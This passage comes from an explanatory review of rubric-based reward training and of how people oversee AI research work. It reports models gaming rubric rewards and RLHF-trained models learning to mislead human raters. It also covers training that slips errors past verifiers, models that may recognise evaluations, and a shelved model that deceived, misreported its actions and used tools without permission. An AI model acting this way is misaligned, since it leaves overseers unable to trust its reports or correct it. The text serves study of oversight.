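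Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap between rubric scores and quality to incomplete rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The table supports both explanations. Grouping improved results without changing the criteria, so the improvement must come from the mapping. But no mapping brought appropriateness back to 54.1, and a formula can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. The untrained model also had an advantage on appropriateness, because its cautious answers avoided many faults while leaving out most of what the conversations required.

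In science, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost, while regrouping the original criteria or asking for one score recovered at most 3.2. In writing, quality rose by 16 points even with a weighted sum, and the researchers could not explain why.

Rubric rewards are not always the best use of a rubric dataset. Training the model to imitate sample answers, with no reward, produced an appropriateness score of 66.3, higher than any of the rewards did. The model's overall HealthBench score was also slightly higher than with the rewritten groups. However, imitation lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests by more than 5 points each.

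### Other fixes

Yang and colleagues tried removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is kept. For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline in scores but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

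Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers did worse than no fix, at 27.0% in medicine. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting put more pressure on the criteria the model was already learning to exploit.

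Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score can fall while the total rises. Their method compares answers separately on each dimension, so that a dimension with many criteria doesn't dominate. It also uses overall preferences between answers to look for missing dimensions.

Other methods reduce errors before they reach the formula. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes values such as times or option letters from an answer and checks them with a program, leaving the other criteria to an AI judge. A gate is safer on a criterion that a program can check, because the judge's opinion doesn't decide whether the answer passes.

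Developers can also replace yes-or-no grades with the judge's estimated probability that an answer meets each criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so these grades are often almost the same as a yes or no and may add little guidance near a floor.

### Deciding whether to trust a rubric

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. In *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026), a model based on Qwen3-8B chose the better of two responses 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better response from the worse, so some of this difference results from the rating method.

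C2 trains the judge to recognize bad rubrics. For each pair of responses, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure whether each one moves the judge towards or away from the known preference. One model then learns to write helpful rubrics, while the judge learns to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before choosing a response. If the judge labels a rubric "misleading", it starts again without the rubric.

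On RM-Bench, a test of such choices, C2 was 87.8% accurate, compared with 81.3% for a similar judge without rubrics. Averaged over four tests, it did as well as a judge using rubrics from a model four times larger. With another base model, Tulu3-8B, C2 gained 3.3 points, while using the larger model's rubrics gained 15.4. Models trained on C2's choices also won more comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, even after correction for length.

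C2 lets the judge overrule a rubric, much as an expert can overrule a formula in an exceptional case. But the judge accepts or rejects the rubric as a whole, so one bad criterion can lead it to discard several good ones. C2 also learns what counts as helpful from existing preferences and picks up any bias they contain.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) has an AI agent explore a software project before it writes the rubric. The criteria cover whether a proposed fix changes the right files, meets the request, avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests, and will run. A judge passes or fails the fix on each criterion, and a weighted sum gives a score from 0 to 1. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 proposed fixes for each problem solved 54.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, when one model wrote the fixes and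 40.6% when another did. Both results were at least 3.5 percentage points better than the best alternative method.

*Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on this work, reports that these results fell by 1.4 and 4.0 points when the agent had no access to the project. When a fix passed the project's tests but scored badly on the rubric, the low score reflected a substantial problem in 54% of cases. Incorrect fixes often scored well for avoiding shortcuts, so they earn some credit in a weighted sum. That does little harm when the score is only used to pick the best of 16 fixes. Using it as a training reward, which Raghavendra and colleagues leave for future work, would give a model many more chances to exploit it.

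### Why authors adapt more slowly

Researchers also adapt to what reviewers reward. For example, Lee expected grant applicants to play down what was new in their plans. But an author gets only a few reviews of each submission, often months after writing it, and may face different reviewers and a different review form the next time. Authors also have reasons to care about more than the score, since colleagues may later rely on their results or find their mistakes.

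*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* graded 8 answers to each of 64 prompts at every training step in its medical experiments. Over 300 steps, the total was 153,600 graded answers, about twice the number of reviews ICLR received in 2026. All the feedback went to a single model, and the rubrics stayed the same throughout. In a repeat of the experiment with a weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

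A conference can change its review form before the next year's submissions arrive, but developers have to catch the problem during a training run, and the reward doesn't reveal it because it keeps rising. They can have a stronger judge grade samples at regular intervals, as Yang and colleagues did, and stop training when its scores begin to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid the need for a second judge by measuring how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when shown the rubric. In their four main runs, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

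## Using criteria to oversee AI work that people cannot fully check

AI developers want AI systems to take over part of the research on making AI safe. People would then have to judge work that they could not have done themselves, some of which they could not check line by line. The argument for borrowing the methods of peer review has four premises:

1. Judging research takes less skill and effort than doing it.
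2. Reviewers judge research better when they score separate criteria.
3. A sensible mapping turns good criterion scores into good verdicts.
4. All this still holds when the author is an AI system and the reviewer is a person or a weaker model.

The second and third premises have mixed support. At scientific conventions, people agreed more when they gave separate scores, and in hiring, fixed formulas did better than experts. But splitting a rubric rarely helped AI judges. Most of the dispute about automated safety research concerns the first and fourth premises.

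### Is judging easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, defends the first premise. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives five reasons, including that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, alignment research among them. Leike also argues that people only need to align a system that can make more progress than they can, not solve every alignment problem themselves.

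In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extends the claim to academic research in general. Exceptions came up in the discussion, such as signing your name, which is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Leike answers that the principle only has to hold for the tasks we care about.

Peer review supports the claim that checking work takes less effort than producing it, since a reviewer spends hours on a paper that took months. It gives less support to the claim that checking is accurate, because the two NeurIPS committees often disagreed. Reviewers there were better at spotting weak papers than at picking the best, which is encouraging if an overseer only has to reject bad work. But an overseer who relies on a safety result has to be confident that it contains no serious flaw, which is harder than finding one flaw in a bad paper.

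Solving a large sudoku can take very long, while checking a completed grid is quick. But sudoku belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check, so this common example doesn't settle whether research belongs in a similar class.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doesn't think work is generally easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces a wide disagreement with another researcher, Paul Christiano, to this question. If checking were generally easy, people could safely delegate almost anything. As a counterexample, Wentworth expects that close study of most of the ordinary goods in his house would reveal faults he never noticed when buying them, and manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

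The objection applies to rubrics because a list of criteria helps only if its author knows which questions to ask, and someone without expertise often doesn't. This is less of a problem for grant reviewers, who share training with the applicants.

An overseer doesn't have to classify every borderline case and can send doubtful work back for a clearer version, as journal editors do. This works when the overseer can see a weakness but isn't sure how serious it is. If the overseer can't see the weakness, repeated revision may remove only the visible faults, making the work more convincing without fixing the hidden one.

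In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between Leike's and Wentworth's. He argues that the difficulty of automating alignment research depends on how people can evaluate the work. He is most optimistic about research that they can test through experiments or formal methods such as proofs. Other sciences need the same kinds of evaluation, and there is market pressure to get that evaluation right. Research closer to philosophy or futurism can't be tested in either way, and Carlsmith thinks the human track record there looks worse. He calls this research "conceptual" because of how people evaluate it, regardless of the skills needed to produce it. Relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it against observations.

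Carlsmith's plan is to automate the testable research first and use the results to help automate the rest. Peer review gives some reason to separate the two. Reviewers can point to an error in a proof, but people who have read the same paper often still disagree about the value of its contribution. Separate criterion scores at least show how much of a verdict rests on these less testable judgments, which an overall score hides.

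Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that using AI agents to do alignment research could fail even if the agents are not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so the agents could produce a safety assessment that is compelling but badly wrong. Even small error rates can lead to this. Suppose an assessment depends on 20 findings, each with a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 are right, but a reviewer who checked a few would probably find nothing wrong.

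Leike's more recent version of the argument relies less on checking every result. He proposes very thoroughly aligning an AI somewhat below superhuman level, then having it do thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months. A commentary from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in *Jan Leike*, calls this the best hope but says it assumes that current alignment methods work deeply and that there is a "golden middle" where a system is simple enough to align fully and smart enough to do useful research. Trust in the AI would then replace some of the reviewing, but someone would still have to judge whether the AI deserves that trust, which is one of the hardest evaluations to make.

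### How overseeing AI differs from reviewing papers

A peer reviewer usually knows about as much as the author, but a person overseeing an AI system may know much less than the system does. In that case, disagreement between overseers is a poor guide to how often they are wrong, because they may all accept a wrong step that none of them can follow.

Training makes the gap worse when developers reward a system for persuading its overseers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested models before and after training on human approval. Although nobody had instructed the models to deceive, they became better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

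Training can also make work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to write math solutions that a weaker model could verify. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking these solutions, but less accurate at checking solutions from a version trained to slip errors past the verifier. Whether judging work is easier than doing it therefore depends partly on what the author has learned to do, and a fixed review form won't reveal whether the author learned to write checkable work or to hide errors.

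Overseeing AI also involves far more material than peer review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A person reading one of those chats per minute, day and night, would need about 253 years to finish, but could read all of ICLR's 2026 reviews at the same rate in 53 days. At this scale, overseers have to rely on automated judges, which tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The lapse also shows that a gate, such as a filter, can fail simply because it isn't running.

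The last difference favors AI oversight. Funders rarely learn what a rejected project would have achieved, but developers can run a program, wait for a forecast to resolve or plant errors whose location they know. Anthropic had AI agents devise methods for fixing ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. People could judge the best method against deception by its results, without assessing whether the agents' reasoning was elegant or their idea original. The method improved scores on safety benchmarks without reducing capability, and it held up in a separate audit that used multi-turn conversations. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

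The value of such tests depends on what they measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks. A second kind of test reduces this worry, as the audit did here, unless a model can recognize both as tests. Developers also can't calibrate their judgments of catastrophic risk against real outcomes, because that would mean letting catastrophes happen.

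### Does help improve the overseer's judgment?

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by helping the overseer. Some experiments count the flaws that people find, which is close to measuring criterion judgments, and others count correct final verdicts.

Early work on AI critiques focused on finding flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had a language model criticize summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticize computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Neither paper's main result shows that people made better decisions about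 whether to accept the work.

The second step doesn't seem to follow automatically. At AAAI 2026, few reviewers and committee members said the AI reviews had changed their view of the paper, and those who did may have been right or wrong to change it.

In a debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that short debates did not make people more accurate. Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people argue about a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing one expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

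In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

In these studies, though, the judge's main disadvantage was not having a text that the debaters could quote. An overseer of advanced research may have the whole text and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both situations using AI judges. The judges did better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks without hidden information.

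Two studies from 2025 disagree about how far such help carries over to people with opinions of their own. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about subjects such as COVID-19. Judges who saw two AI advisers argue were about 10% more accurate than those with a single adviser, but people who started out skeptical of mainstream views improved less. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told people that a model was right most of the time but not always. The forms of help they tested gave no overall advantage, though showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In their second study, doing research online made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

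Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier, more optimistic results and concluded that those results probably depended on people knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

It is also hard for an overseer to improve on a model that is usually right. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time. An overseer who catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 6% of its correct answers ends up with an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 89.6%, slightly worse than accepting everything. Overall accuracy counts missed errors and false alarms equally, so the overseer may still be worth having if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

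There is less evidence about splitting work into parts for people to check. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had a model divide its programs into simpler pieces. Non-experts given these pieces solved 33.3% more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast. But they were repairing programs and could see whether a repair worked. Splitting the task had mixed results for AI judges.

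| Study | Help | Judgments of particular points | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | AI critiques of summaries | About 50% more flaws found | Not established |
| McAleese and colleagues | AI critiques of code | More bugs caught, with some false reports | Not established |
| Biswas and colleagues | AI reviews of papers | Rated better at identifying errors | 13.8% changed their view; accuracy unknown |
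| Khan and colleagues | Debate over a hidden text | Not measured | Human accuracy up from 60% to 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate over disputed claims | Not measured | About 10% better than with one adviser |
| Recchia and colleagues | Several simple kinds of help | Not measured | No overall gain |

In the missing experiment, overseers would use a rubric to score work on each criterion and give a verdict, with and without help such as an AI critique. Both the scores and the verdicts would then be compared with a known answer. If the critique improved the soundness score but left a wrong verdict unchanged, the remaining problem would be how overseers turn scores into verdicts. If both stayed wrong, a better formula for combining scores wouldn't help, because the scores themselves would be wrong.

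### The same verdict on different grounds

Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models shows how much an overall verdict can leave out. The Next Web reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the assessment is 186 pages long and has three threat models, of which misalignment is the most formalized.

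In that part of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes eight numbered claims before giving an overall assessment. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The eight claims work much like criterion scores, expressed in words instead of numbers.

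The claim about pervasive misalignment rests on four narrower claims, which Anthropic rates only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at 1 to 1, and each piece of evidence alone would cut them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Four independent pieces would cut the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that tests would expose a misaligned model, the probability stays near 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

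METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

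A simple model shows why the grounds matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, misaligned and not stopped by safeguards, and that the probabilities multiply:

| | Capable enough | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk if the next model is capable enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Second assessor | 1% | 50% | 60% | 0.3% | 30% |

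These numbers are invented and are not estimates from Anthropic or METR. The two assessors agree exactly on the current model but differ tenfold on the next. Someone who compared only their verdicts would think the second assessor had confirmed the first one's assessment.

The review was also narrower than an independent replication. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement is therefore better evidence about whether the written argument is sound than about any facts Anthropic left out.

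A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly accepted that the risk was low but disputed a central part of the reasoning, relying instead on experience with past models and their limited capabilities. METR also wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk by automating research.

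In November, METR looked at automated research again, with more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold resembles a gate because it marks the point at which the company's plans should change. Two assessors can agree on the overall risk and still disagree about whether a model has passed that point.

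### A model that failed on alignment

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 looks more like the use of a gate, a criterion that a model must pass whatever its other strengths. The model was due in October, and Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment testing. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

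Greater capability evidently did not make up for these failures. That fits a gate, but it also fits a weighted sum that gives alignment a large weight, or an executive's overall judgment. Telling these apart would require knowing whether OpenAI set a floor before the tests and whether a larger gain in capability would have changed the decision. OpenAI told Ray that the model had narrowly missed its standard (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026), which suggests there was a floor but doesn't show where it was.

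Overseers have a good reason to treat honesty in particular as a gate, because they often learn what an agent did from the agent's own account. If the agent misreports its actions, their scores for accuracy and safety also become less reliable, so high scores on those criteria are weak evidence that the dishonesty doesn't matter. Asking permission too often doesn't make the other scores less reliable, so it could reasonably count as one consideration among several.

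### Scoring each criterion independently

Separate assessors could score each criterion without seeing the others' scores or an overall verdict. The convention experiment and the Israeli army's interviews both support scoring criteria separately. Independent scores would also have shown at once that METR relied mostly on capabilities, while Anthropic also relied on alignment and safeguards.

But criteria in a safety assessment depend on each other. An excellent result on an alignment test means little if another assessor has found that the model can tell when it is being tested. Someone who scored only alignment, without seeing that finding, would give full credit, and a formula that combined the scores would carry the mistake into the overall verdict. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, AI judges that had to explain their verdicts also did worse when they scored each criterion in a separate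 call.

A randomized experiment could compare independent with joint scoring on work containing planted flaws. Half of the flaws should be visible within a single criterion, and half only when someone compares two criteria. Each group would need about 350 judgments to detect an increase from 60% to 70% in the share of flaws caught, with 80% power at the usual significance level. If independent scoring helped with the first kind of flaw and hurt with the second, overseers could score separately and then discuss how the criteria interact.

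### Fixing the combination rule beforehand

Before testing a model, a company could state how it will turn criterion scores into a decision. The main evidence for setting the rule in advance comes from hiring and admissions, where much of the advantage of fixed rules came from treating every case alike. Making the rule public would also address part of Cotra's complaint that companies don't make structured, standardized claims that outsiders can verify or falsify. The company would then find it harder to lower a standard after a valuable model missed it.

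But a consistent rule can still be wrong, and a company can change it. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. The changes may be justified, but a threshold offers less protection if it changes between reports. If the rule also sets a training reward, the system will learn to exploit gaps in the rule, as models trained on weighted sums did.

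Companies also have too few cases to fit weights for decisions about releasing models. By Dawes's rule, fitting weights for eight criteria would require 120 to 160 models with known outcomes, so gates or equal weights are more realistic. For smaller outputs, such as code changes, a company may have thousands of cases. It could fix a rule in advance, apply it to old changes and see whether the rule or the original reviewers better predicted which changes later caused failures. When a company revises a release threshold, it could report the verdict under both the old and new thresholds for at least one cycle.

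### Recording overrides

Someone needs to be able to overrule a fixed rule when it misses a decisive fact. Kuncel and colleagues suggested asking people to explain why they overruled it, as did the NIPS 2016 organizers. This is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and none of the studies here compares decisions with and without a written record.

Written reasons may also be poor evidence of why a person or model overruled the rule. AI judges can produce explanations that support wrong verdicts, and a manager under pressure to release a product can find a respectable argument for releasing it. Requiring written reasons could also discourage a junior reviewer from stopping something dangerous. It would help to let anyone stop an output with a short note, but require a second person's approval to pass one that failed a gate.

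A company could test overrides on low-stakes work by having a team examine each output in depth and decide whether the rule's verdict or the reviewer's was right, without knowing which was which. If overrides that approve outputs were right only 40% of the time and those that stop outputs 70%, the company should restrict the first kind and keep the second. If reviewers repeatedly gave the same good reason for overriding the rule, a criterion is probably missing.

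### Auditing unusual verdicts

Overseers could learn from past reviews how criterion scores usually map to overall verdicts, then check more closely the verdicts that depart from that mapping. AAAI 2022 flagged reviews this way. Few ICLR 2026 reviews were far from the shared mapping, so auditing the extreme cases would be practical. Because the learned mapping can be manipulated, people should make any corrections.

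Such an audit can't find errors that everybody shares. It would pass a false safety finding that scored high on every criterion and received a favorable verdict, the outcome Bowkis and colleagues fear. It would also have missed most of the racial gap at NIH.

Auditors should examine a random sample of unflagged verdicts alongside the flagged ones, without knowing which are which, to measure how many errors the flagging system misses. Suppose the system flags 100 of 10,000 verdicts, and 30 of those 100 are wrong. If 5% of the other 9,900 are also wrong, they contain 495 errors. Flagged verdicts would then be six times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, but checking all the flagged verdicts would find fewer than 6% of the errors.
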